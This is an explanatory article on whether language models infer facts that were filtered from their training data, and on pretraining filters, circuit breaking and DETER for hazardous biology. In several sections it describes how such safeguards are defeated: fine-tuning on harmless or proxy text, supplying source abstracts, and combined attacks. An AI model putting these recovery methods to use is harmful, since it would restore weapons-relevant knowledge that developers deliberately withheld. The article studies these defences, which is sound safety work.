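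The function task used 19 simple mathematical functions with random names. Each document gave an input and its output, such as 19 and 6 for the function that divides by three and rounds down. GPT-3.5 could often write a function's definition and work out the input from the output, even with large constants, as in x + 883. It had trouble with functions that both multiply and add. Some failures are hard to explain. It gave the right definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of working out x + 5, for which it often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3.

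In a harder version, the functions had no names. The researchers picked two functions from a list of five, and each document showed three inputs with their outputs from one of the two. The models learned to produce suitable outputs almost perfectly. They did poorly at identifying the two functions in a multiple-choice question, though better than the baseline.

The last task used variables that are either 0 or 1. Each document stated whether the sum of a few of them was odd or even. For example, if one document states that X1 + X2 is even and another that X1 + X2 + X3 is odd, X3 must be 1. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, and results with Llama 3 were similar.

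GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. They did not test GPT-4 on the named-function task because of the cost. The results suggest that more capable models are better at this kind of inference, but OpenAI had not disclosed how the two models differ or exactly how it fine-tuned them.

### Ruling out lucky answers

A model might answer "Paris" simply because Paris is a famous city, so Treutlein and colleagues also measured how often a model gave that answer when asked about the other hidden places. For the multiple-choice questions about cities, they compared the trained models with untrained ones. The hidden places had random names that changed from run to run, so the models could not have seen them before.

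A city's fame still affected the models' answers. In preliminary tests with Ankara as the hidden city, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could distinguish London from Paris but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. The researchers chose five very large cities to avoid this problem, so the 56% figure applies to favourable cases.

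They also tried putting up to 200 of the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them. The model did worse on every task than when it was trained, and it essentially failed on cities, coins and parities. The comparison is uneven because training used up to 32,000 relevant examples, though increasing the number of documents in the prompt from 10 to 200 hardly helped. Still, the result suggests that the trained models had already made the inference during training. If they had only memorised the documents and made the inference when asked, they should have struggled as much as the model with the documents in its prompt. The researchers did not let GPT-3.5 work through the documents in writing, so the result doesn't show that models generally learn less from a prompt.

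### Birth years that models failed to connect

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*. They fine-tuned models on simple facts about the birth years of invented people, then asked for a third fact that followed from two of these. For example, if BlissfulHarbor was born in 2010 and XenoGlimmer was born in the same year, XenoGlimmer was born in 2010.

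Their main model was Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the three simpler kinds of question, in per cent, was:

| What the model learned, and what it had to infer | Guessing | Facts in separate documents | Facts side by side in training | Facts in the prompt | Separate facts, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two birth years; whether they match | 50 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 100 | 93.5 |
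| A birth year and a same-year link; the other birth year | 5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 100 | 7.5 |
| Two same-year links; a third link | 50 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 89.3 | 52.0 |

The model made few mistakes when the facts were in the prompt. After training on the same facts, it did no better than guessing, even when the facts had appeared next to each other in the training data. Adding thousands of worked examples of the inference helped only slightly. Results from four other models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, were consistent with these.

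The last column comes from a version in which the researchers trained the model to state the relevant facts before answering. This nearly solved the problem when the model needed two birth years, which it recalled correctly 89.8% of the time. When it needed a link between two people, it never recalled the correct link. Hu and colleagues relate this failure to the "reversal curse", the tendency of models that learned "A is B" to fail when they have to start from B.

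### Whether the two studies conflict

The two results are compatible because training rewards different things in each task. In the city task, a model predicts the next distance better if it works out that the place is Paris, so training pushes it towards the hidden fact. In the birth-year task, a model can learn both facts perfectly without connecting them, and connecting them would not improve its predictions. The first task is induction, finding one explanation for many observations, and the second is deduction from two statements.

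Hu and colleagues also used smaller models and acknowledge that more advanced ones, such as GPT-4, might do better. But model size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Treutlein and colleagues found signs of it within GPT-3.5. When they asked the model to apply one hidden function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only six percentage points.

The three notices about the Lantern Museum are more like the birth years than the distances, because a model can predict the text of the poster and the voucher without working out when the museum closes. If a thousand documents each recorded whether the museum was open on one date, the task would be more like the city one, and learning that Tuesday is different would help a model predict them.

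### Combining two facts with and without writing

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, examined the deductive case more closely. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented couples and birthplaces. For example, one document said that Russ is married to Hay, and another said that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model then had to say where Russ's spouse was born. Training included 450 worked cases of this kind, and the test used 243 others.

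The models answered the single questions perfectly. They also did well on the combined question when they were allowed to write out that Russ's spouse is Hay, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Forcing Llama to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, so that it could look them up in the right order, did not change this.

Two changes helped Llama answer some questions immediately. One was putting both facts in the same training document or in the prompt. The other was inventing only the first fact and using a second that Llama had learned in its original training. For example, the researchers taught it that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Llama knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it had always combined the facts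 it knew, it would have answered about 64% of the combined questions correctly, but it answered roughly 20%.

A later experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offers an explanation. They trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on artificial facts. It learned every fact separately but practised combining only some of them. It could combine two facts in a new pairing only if the second fact had already been the second step in a combination it had practised. Longer training did not change this.

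Zhang and colleagues looked inside the model and found that its lower layers correctly worked out the intermediate answer, which would be Hay in the earlier example. The upper layers then had to look up Hay's birthplace. But when the model learned the birthplace as a single fact, its lower layers found it, and the upper layers only learned to pass it on. When the researchers made the lower and upper layers share their weights and ran the signals through them twice, the model succeeded on every kind of combination they tested.

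Writing the intermediate step may help for a similar reason. Once the model has written "Hay", the name enters the bottom layer like any other word, and the model can look up the birthplace as it would if asked only that question. Zhang and colleagues' result may also explain why Llama could use real facts as a second step, since its original training probably gave it plenty of practice with well-known subjects such as programming languages. The food question in the city task also requires the model to use a newly inferred fact, that "City 50337" is Paris, and then a familiar one about French food.

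### Where the ability stands

Evans describes GPT-3, the model in the first experiments, as much weaker than recent models at combining several facts. But newer models do not always score higher. On one causal-reasoning test without written reasoning, *Think Fast* (2026) reports normalised scores of 21.1% for GPT-4o and 37.3% for the newer GPT-5.4, but 30.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 23.7% for its successor, Opus 4.6. This test measures silent reasoning in general, not the ability to connect information across training documents.

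Smaller models struggle even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question about one birth year. Guessing is right 33.3% of the time. Of models with up to eight billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion word fragments, only the largest one with the standard design did better than guessing, at about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 fragments of unrelated text. Hu and colleagues' model did much better with facts in its prompt, perhaps partly because it didn't have to ignore facts about other people.

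Other experiments have extended the inductive result from numbers to behaviour. Evans describes a model that called itself "risk-loving" after being trained to make risky financial choices on data that never mentioned risk. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on the names and habits of fictional chatbots, then showed it sample replies. It correctly named at least one of the chatbots, though it had never seen a conversation with any of them. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) relies on such inference to build its test models. The researchers trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word, using conversations in which the word never appeared.

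### From clean hints to a filtered corpus

All these experiments made the hidden fact much easier to find than a real filter would. City 50337 had more than 5,000 training examples, all about its location. In the coin task, the models saw 1,500 flips of each coin, about twelve times as many as they needed in principle, and went through them four times. A filtered corpus might contain three useful sentences among hundreds of millions of documents. Treutlein and colleagues did not look for the minimum number of hints a model needs, so that number is unclear.

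Every hint about the city also used the same label, "City 50337", whereas real documents may refer to the same thing by different names or describe it without naming it. The models did poorly at identifying functions when the researchers removed the names, even though the documents still shared a format.

A further difference is that the models had already learned about Paris in their original training and only had to connect it with the label "City 50337". A developer who filters out a subject also removes much of what the model would need to recognise it. A model that had never learned of Paris might work out roughly where City 50337 is, but it could not give the city's name or its typical food. Filtering protects less when a model can build the withheld fact from ordinary parts, such as x + 883 from addition and a number.

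Real documents also contain coincidences and errors. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences in five language models, because the models associate ideas whether or not one causes the other. If several museums with cafés close on Tuesdays, a model might conclude from the Lantern Museum's café that it closes on Tuesdays too. A person relying on the answer could not tell whether it came from good hints or a coincidence.

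Some differences might make inference easier in practice. Treutlein and colleagues note that ordinary training data is more varied than their specialised sets, which might help or hinder inference. They also used two models that are now old, and the newer one did better. Even so, they thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show this ability where it mattered for safety, because that would require much more complex reasoning.

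When hints are sparse, written reasoning seems the more likely way for a model to infer the fact. If the model has learned three separate facts and can think before answering, it may state them one by one and combine them, as Balesni and colleagues' models did with two. It would still need to recall the right facts, and Hu and colleagues' model could not recall links between people even after the researchers had trained it to look for them. It would also need to recognise which facts belong together, which was the hard part for people who combined published literatures.

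A developer can test whether a model inferred a filtered fact during training and whether it could still infer the fact when asked. A fact inferred during training is stored in the model's weights, so a closed-book test can find it just as it finds a memorised one. If the model must answer immediately and scores low, that is good evidence that it did not infer the tested facts during training. To find out whether it holds separate hints that it could still put together, the developer has to let it reason in writing before it answers.

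## Deep Ignorance: filtered models tested with and without the source text

Outsiders can rarely tell what a commercial model never learned, because developers seldom publish their training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025, revised February 2026), O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained their own models. They trained one on ordinary data and others on the same data without the documents that a filter had linked to hazardous biology. They kept the design and the amount of training the same, so they could attribute differences in what the models knew to the filter.

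The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. They were mainly concerned about open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies, and anyone with a copy can retrain it until a safeguard added late in training stops working. The researchers hoped it would be harder to teach a model knowledge it never had than to restore knowledge that a safeguard had suppressed.

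### The filter and the models

The filter has two parts, a word list and a classifier. To make the word list, the researchers had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers that the makers of WMDP had labelled as proxy knowledge. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers were in proxy papers, which left 6,178 terms. Searching for words takes little compute, so they could check all 410 million documents in the main training set. Documents with fewer than two of the terms passed without further review.

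The classifier is a small language model called ModernBERT. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents to score, from 0 to 1, how likely a text is to contain proxy knowledge. It rejected a document if any part scored above 0.0105. This low threshold removed many harmless documents so that few hazardous ones would be missed. In the paper's illustration, a sentence about the philosopher Albert Camus passes the word list. Advice to cover your cough goes to the classifier because it mentions pathogens, and the classifier keeps it.

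Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The main phase used 500 billion tokens of web text. The final phase used 50 billion tokens, half from more web text and half from sources such as scientific papers, Wikipedia and practice questions.

O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on two versions of the filter. The strong filter removed every document flagged by the word list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase (about 34.5 million) and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it also used the classifier to check the flagged documents, and removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents. The researchers replaced those with other documents that the word list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.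 They trained the filtered models on some documents twice to reach 550 billion tokens.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed to train a model, and the computing contract for all the models came to $476,000. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the download page for the unfiltered model, describes a collection of 18 models that other researchers can use to study the effects of removing the documents.

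### Scores without the text

The researchers tested the models closed-book on the two cleaned sets of WMDP biology questions. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, the broad academic test. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Completion (1,076 questions) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

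Only the completion format avoids showing the options side by side, and guessing still scores 25% on it. With 1,076 questions, a guesser's score typically varies by about 1.3 points by chance, so neither filtered model did clearly better than guessing. Two more models, for which the classifier also reviewed documents in the main phase, scored 25.7% and 25.2%.

In multiple choice, the filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above chance, and test-taking skill probably accounts for much of this. A model that sees all four options can compare them and reject one that looks out of place, which it can't do in the completion format. The 868 questions exclude those that three other models all guessed correctly, but they must still include some that only one or two could guess. The filtered models scored 49% and 57% on the excluded questions, so they could evidently use clues in the options.

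Another result supports the same conclusion. When O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' internal signals to draw out correct answers, the filtered models improved at multiple choice but not at completion. They suspect the alteration made the models better at multiple-choice tests in general.

Deep Ignorance also considers whether the filter had removed so many practice questions that the filtered models were simply worse at taking tests. The unfiltered model and a filtered one received further training on 98,764 multiple-choice questions, which had been screened with the word list to remove hazardous biology. Both models' scores rose by about two points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

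The completion format can also understate what a model knows. A model may recognise the right answer among four options but give a wrong one a higher probability when it sees each separately. Some of the extra points in multiple choice may also come from general knowledge of biology, which can let a model rule out some options without knowing the withheld fact. The completion scores are good evidence that the filtered models can't recall the answers, but weaker evidence that they know nothing relevant.

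The scores also fit the idea that small models don't piece together much from scattered hints. The word list caught about 98% of the labelled test documents that contained proxy knowledge, so some hazardous documents probably remained in the training data, along with others that only hinted at the facts. The models did no better than guessing in the completion format, so they probably hadn't worked out many of the tested facts during training. They might have combined some hints if they had been able to reason in writing.

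General ability hardly changed. The average over MMLU and three tests of language and common sense was 56.05% for the unfiltered model, 55.53% with the strong filter and 57.88% with the weak one. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Scores on that test also rose by 8 to 10 points after the extra multiple-choice practice, so small differences in training seem to affect them a lot.

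### Circuit breaking

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method tries to disrupt a finished model's processing of a chosen subject. Like RMU, it works on the signals between the model's layers. Training keeps the signals for ordinary text close to what they were, while pushing the signals for text on the hazardous subject until they are at right angles to the original ones.

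A signal is a long list of numbers. Two lists are orthogonal if multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products gives zero. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) are orthogonal because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. When the changed signal is orthogonal to the original, a later layer that reads along the original direction gets nothing from it. The method makes these changes through adapters, small sets of extra weights, at six of the model's 32 layers. A stronger version also disturbs the model's signals during training to bring out the unwanted knowledge, so that the model is trained to suppress it even then.

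In the closed-book tests, circuit breaking and filtering did about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better in multiple choice and filtering slightly better in completion. A tester could hardly tell from these scores alone which model had learned the subject.

### Retraining on harmless and hazardous text

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to the hazardous subject. The models with circuit breaking soon started answering the biology questions again, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

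As in Deeb and Roger's experiments, the retraining could not have supplied the answers, so the models with circuit breaking must already have had them in their weights. The paper quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. Ordinary retraining can disturb the wrapper without touching the knowledge underneath, but the filtered models had little such knowledge to uncover. This difference is the study's clearest evidence that circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge and filtering kept the models from acquiring it. The result also means that a company could accidentally remove circuit breaking by adapting a model to its own documents.

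In a harder test, the researchers trained each model on WMDP's collection of 24,453 proxy papers for about 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and 305 million tokens. Deeb and Roger's longest retraining had 1,570 steps. A higher score after training on these papers doesn't necessarily mean that a model recovered old knowledge, because the collection includes the papers behind WMDP's questions. A model that had never learned the subject could learn it from them.

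All the models improved. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little retraining, while the filtered models were still noticeably below that level at the end. They published the scores during retraining only as charts. One would expect this difference in speed if the model with circuit breaking only had to recover the knowledge and the filtered models had to learn it.

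The revised version adds a test in which O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on 80,000 documents the filter had removed, choosing those the classifier had scored highest in the final phase. For the same number of tokens, these documents raised the scores less than the proxy papers did, especially in the completion format. The researchers expect the difference would shrink if someone had everything the filter removed.

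Deep Ignorance claims only that filtering resists retraining, and the researchers don't expect it to hold up against unlimited good data. They think the main obstacle is finding suitable text, because someone who can run a few hundred training steps can probably run several thousand more at little cost. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, although the papers came from PubMed, a public database of medical research. Much of the value presumably came from the experts' selection of papers, as it did with the bibliography that officials removed from the Livermore report. Nobody has measured how the effort of making such a collection relates to how well a model learns from it.

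### Training on false information

O'Brien and colleagues also expected that teaching a filtered model false information about the subject would protect it better than leaving a gap. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of the proxy papers. One contained errors that only an expert would notice. In the other, Claude replaced most of the content with high-school cell biology, which left the text close to nonsense. They mixed the rewritten papers into the data for the final phase of training.

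Training the filtered models on false papers didn't work. It often raised their scores on the hazardous questions instead of lowering them. The models learned the subject slightly more slowly during later retraining, as measured by multiple-choice tests, but other tests showed no benefit.

False statements can't teach correct facts if the rewriting works as intended, so O'Brien and colleagues looked for other explanations. They suspect that exposure to so much biological vocabulary made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. They also think the falsehoods contradicted one another because Claude rewrote each paper separately. If a developer altered a hundred leaflets about the Lantern Museum so that each gave a different wrong closing day, a model trained on them would learn that museums have closing days but would have no reason to settle on any particular false one. An earlier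 experiment at Anthropic gave a model false beliefs, so a more consistent set of documents might work better.

Filtering also seems to work only for some purposes. The researchers tested two models from an earlier study, one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted retraining only slightly better than the other, and it was more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt included example answers. Both models were small, though, with 1.7 billion parameters each. The researchers hypothesize that filtering works better for scientific facts because they are precise and appear in few documents, whereas a model can be rude or obliging without any precise knowledge.

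### The same questions with the abstract

The central experiment used 1,000 abstracts from WMDP's proxy papers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote one multiple-choice question about each. According to O'Brien and colleagues, an expert should know the answer without the abstract, and a non-expert should find the question hard without it but trivial with it. The models answered each question twice, once without the abstract and once with it in the prompt.

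The researchers give the results only as a bar chart, with no exact scores in the text or appendices. O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as nearly at chance without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did much better and came close to the unfiltered model. One possible reason for the remaining gap is that the unfiltered model could combine the abstract with what it already knew.

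Shumailov and colleagues had predicted this result without an experiment. The improvement must come mainly from reading the abstracts. They are unlikely to have merely prompted the models to recall suppressed knowledge, because retraining on harmless data had restored none of it.

When the researchers added circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models could no longer make good use of the abstracts. Filtering affects only what a model learns in training, but circuit breaking scrambles the signals a topic produces while the model is running. A passage in the prompt produces similar signals to a remembered fact, so circuit breaking disrupts both. Peng and colleagues had found a similar effect with RMU and treated it as a defect to repair. O'Brien and colleagues considered it a useful safeguard, though it also hinders a doctor who pastes in a paper for a good reason.

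The two methods therefore make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Filtering holds up well against retraining but not against a supplied text, and the reverse is true of circuit breaking. Models with both defences also better resisted attempts to draw out knowledge through examples in the prompt or changes to their internal signals. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood a combined attack.

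O'Brien and colleagues compare the open-book test to a search tool that always finds the right page. Real searches also return irrelevant or contradictory pages, which could lower a model's score. They note that a user with such a tool could search without the model. They also note that a developer could put the models' reading ability to good use by giving source documents only to trusted users.

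### Small models and stated answers

The researchers stopped training the unfiltered model once it could pass 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. It scored 53%, whereas six other open-weight models of similar or smaller size scored between 61% and 72%. In the completion format it was only about 11 points above guessing, so the filter had little knowledge to remove. A larger model trained on more data might retain facts from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses, and it would probably be better at using a supplied text. Both effects would make filtering less protective in a frontier model, but the study can't show how large they are because all its filtered biology models were the same size.

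The filter also had an unusual advantage, because its word list and much of the classifier's training data came from the same collection of papers as the benchmark's questions. A developer who wants to filter another subject needs a comparable set of labelled examples, and may not know in advance which facts matter most. The classifier's other training data included lectures, exams and web pages, which should help it recognise the subject in different kinds of text, but the tests concentrated on knowledge from scientific papers.

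The researchers stress that WMDP doesn't directly measure whether a model can help someone cause harm, which may also require other abilities, such as interpreting images or using tools. Their models handled only text and had not gone through the usual training to follow instructions. Their attempts to bring the knowledge back show only what those methods could recover, and other methods might recover more.

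The main limit of this test as evidence about inference is that each abstract contained the answer, so a model could often succeed by finding the relevant sentence. In instructions printed in an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues told Claude to write questions whose answers were in the text but took background knowledge to work out. If Claude followed these instructions, some questions needed a step or two of reasoning, which might also explain why the unfiltered model kept a small lead. But the paper doesn't separate these questions from those that only required reading.

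A test of compositional derivation would instead give a filtered model several papers, none of which states the answer, and compare it with an unfiltered model given the same papers. If the missing background helps in connecting the papers, the filtered model should fall further behind than it did with a single abstract. If general knowledge of biology is enough to connect them, the gap should stay small.

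## How much science a filter must remove

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* kept 6.9-billion-parameter models from learning much hazardous biology and barely affected their general knowledge. An imprecise filter could do more harm to a company that sells its models to biologists and chemists. Anthropic ran its own experiment in 2025 and later explained why it did not rely on filtering to prevent chemical and biological misuse.

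### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They compared six ways of scoring how harmful a document is. The method that used the least compute searched for names from a list, while one of those that used the most had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each document against written rules. They tested these classifiers on harmful and harmless documents that Claude wrote. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 means a classifier flags every harmful document and no harmless ones. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and used little enough compute to run on the whole training set.

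These scores were a poor guide to how well a filter works. When Chen and colleagues combined the two classifiers, the filtered model did slightly better on hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. They therefore used the small classifier alone.

They then trained pairs of medium-sized models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on the same number of filtered documents. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. The drop of 2.9 points is about 9% of the original score, but Chen and colleagues report a reduction of 33%, because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would achieve. The share of this part that survived filtering is

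(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67,

so the filter removed the remaining 33%. With the correction for guessing used earlier, the share of answers the model knew fell from 11.6% to 7.7%.

Subtracting chance is reasonable, but it leaves a small number, so small errors matter. If the 0.4 points are standard errors, the true reduction could easily be 28% or 39%. The result also comes from one of several filter settings the researchers tried, so it may be slightly overstated.

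The same calculation gives a reduction of 42% to 50% for the two main filters in *Deep Ignorance* on multiple-choice questions, and at least 84% when the models could not see the options side by side. Test-taking skill survives filtering, so Anthropic's 33% may also understate how much knowledge its filter removed.

At the chosen setting, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, programming or ordinary science. Stricter settings mainly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology.

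### Why Anthropic did not rely on filtering

In January 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, wrote on X to explain the company's decision. He granted that filtering is appealing because if a model knew little about a dangerous subject, nobody could trick it into helping, and a thief who stole its weights would gain little.

But filters that removed only information directly about chemical and biological weapons had fairly small effects on what the models could do. Broader filters gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but that an effective filter would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models increasingly use tools to do their own research. Anthropic preferred classifiers that monitor a model while it is being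 used.

This account is compatible with the earlier experiment. A drop of 2.9 points can be real and still too small for a company that wants to keep a model from helping someone make a weapon. The experiment also did not involve tools or source texts, and Chen and colleagues left open how much of the lost ability a suitable prompt would restore.

The main weakness of Wei's account is that he published no data. One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers said outsiders would need to know how much neighbouring knowledge the filters removed, how sophisticated the filters were, and whether the tests resembled exams or practical tasks. He also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, which in his own project had prevented most of the damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. He could not tell whether Anthropic had run all the experiments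 or extrapolated from simpler ones.

Other critics noted that much of the argument consists of predictions. The prediction about tools has some support, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered far more questions when given the source text. The prediction about harm to science is harder to judge without figures. Even if the harm were large, a developer could limit it by offering a filtered model to the public and training a second version on the removed material for registered scientists. Wei's reasoning also applies less to open-weight models, whose users can leave out any monitoring.

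A participant in the same discussion claimed that Anthropic had already tried filtering with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The participant said the company had hoped to keep the model below a threshold called ASL-3 but could not show that it had succeeded. The threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons. In the model's system card, Anthropic confirms that it could not conclusively rule out ASL-3 capabilities and that it released the model with ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

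The claim about the filter is harder to verify. The card's general description of the training data mentions filtering methods such as deduplication and classification, which may or may not include a weapons filter. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* gives much the same description for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists the protections for models at this level, including classifiers, monitoring and rewards for people who find weaknesses. It does not list a filter on training data, but this is only weak evidence against the claim, because the report concerns models already in use.

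The standard in the system card was demanding, whatever the training data contained. Anthropic gave the model search and research tools in its knowledge tests, so a filter would have had to keep the model below the threshold even when it could look things up.

### Entanglement

Wei's worry about useful science concerns a problem researchers call entanglement, in which the knowledge that lets a model infer a hazardous fact is often also what makes the model useful.

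Suppose a developer wants a model to help visitors to the Lantern Museum without being able to work out its closing day. A filter that removes only the sentences stating the day leaves the three notices that imply it. Removing the tour poster as well prevents the model from inferring the day, but then the model can't tell visitors when the tours run. If the training data also include a bus timetable with no museum stop on Tuesdays, removing the poster is not enough.

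As before, K is the knowledge the model retains and f is the withheld fact. Let g be something useful that the model should still be able to work out. The developer wants to remove enough from K that f no longer follows from it but g still does. This is possible without loss only if every way of deriving f depends on something that useful work doesn't need. If there are few ways to derive f, or if they all depend on one unusual piece of knowledge, removing a little may be enough. If there are many and they all rely on textbook chemistry, the developer has to either remove some of that chemistry or accept that the model can infer f.

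Hazardous and useful knowledge can also be hard to separate merely because they appear in the same documents. A more precise filter can remove the hazardous sentences and keep the rest of the page, but it doesn't help when a single fact has both hazardous and useful applications. The losses in chemistry and biology that Chen and colleagues saw with strict settings could come from either problem, or from a classifier that mistook harmless documents for harmful ones, so they do not prove that the useful knowledge had to be removed.

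Broad filters seem to work better than narrow ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering limits harmful capabilities more effectively when it covers a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering a whole field of science or engineering appears to give more lasting protection than filtering a niche topic. Entanglement would explain this, since a model can more easily fill a small gap using the surrounding knowledge. The filters most likely to work would therefore also remove the largest amount of useful science.

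### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to discard less useful text by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They were partly inspired by GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some French from short phrases in English documents. A document filter strict enough to catch every such phrase would also discard a lot of English.

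Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, its closest neighbour. A classifier marked each token as medical or not by looking at the words on both sides, since "virus" can mean a disease or a computer program. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, called token removal, it did not learn to predict them either, and a blank marker replaced them in the text it read.

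Rathi and Radford mainly measured loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next. They then estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered model did. For the largest model, this was less than a 7,000th of the computing the filtered model had used with token removal, and about a 30th with document filtering. They call these a 7,000-fold and a 30-fold slowdown.

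Such multiples correspond to smaller differences in loss than they suggest, because loss falls slowly as training compute grows. Suppose every doubling of compute reduced loss by 5%. A 7,000-fold slowdown is about 12.8 doublings, so the filtered model's loss would be 1/0.95^12.8, or about 1.9, times the unfiltered model's. A 30-fold slowdown would raise the loss by less than 30%.

The other tests also showed a large effect. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores outside biology and medicine did not noticeably change. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. When the models had to answer health questions in their own words, they often produced nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

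Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones. Strict filters also did less damage to larger models' performance on the permitted subjects, since these models could learn those subjects from the text that remained. But the strictest settings still lowered performance on everything.

These results weaken Wei's argument to the extent that it depends on coarse filters. They provide less evidence about inference from shared knowledge, because medicine contains many facts and terms that aren't needed in biology. The trend with size may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter missed, or from a few examples supplied by a search tool.

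### Training against the removed text

Filters normally discard the text they remove, but Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of it to train models against medicine. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text, and kept the most medical quarter of these as negative examples. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they ran one step of gradient ascent on the negative examples.

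Gradient ascent often damages a finished model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that it does less harm here because ordinary training continues alongside it and keeps the model's predictions on other subjects useful.

They then retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The amount of text this took, in millions of tokens, was:

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | DETER | DETER relative to document filtering |
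|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3.05 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.07 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 13.53 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20.36 times |

The method was also fairly selective, since most of the damage it added beyond document filtering was to medicine rather than biology. In the largest model, it raised loss on the correct answers to medical questions by 4.09, compared with 1.27 for document filtering alone. For biology questions, the increases were 0.59 and 0.44.

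The relative gain is large, but the barrier remains low because 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's original training text. DETER's lead over token filtering on medical questions also disappeared by the end of the longest retraining. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model from scratch only once, and they caution that the trend may not extend to larger models or to actually hazardous subjects.

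### What loss leaves out

In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models had still not caught up on hazardous biology questions after 305 million tokens of retraining, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed about 0.1 million to catch up on medical papers. The studies used different models and subjects, and they also measured catching up differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on the papers, which a model may lower by learning their vocabulary and style long before it learns the facts.

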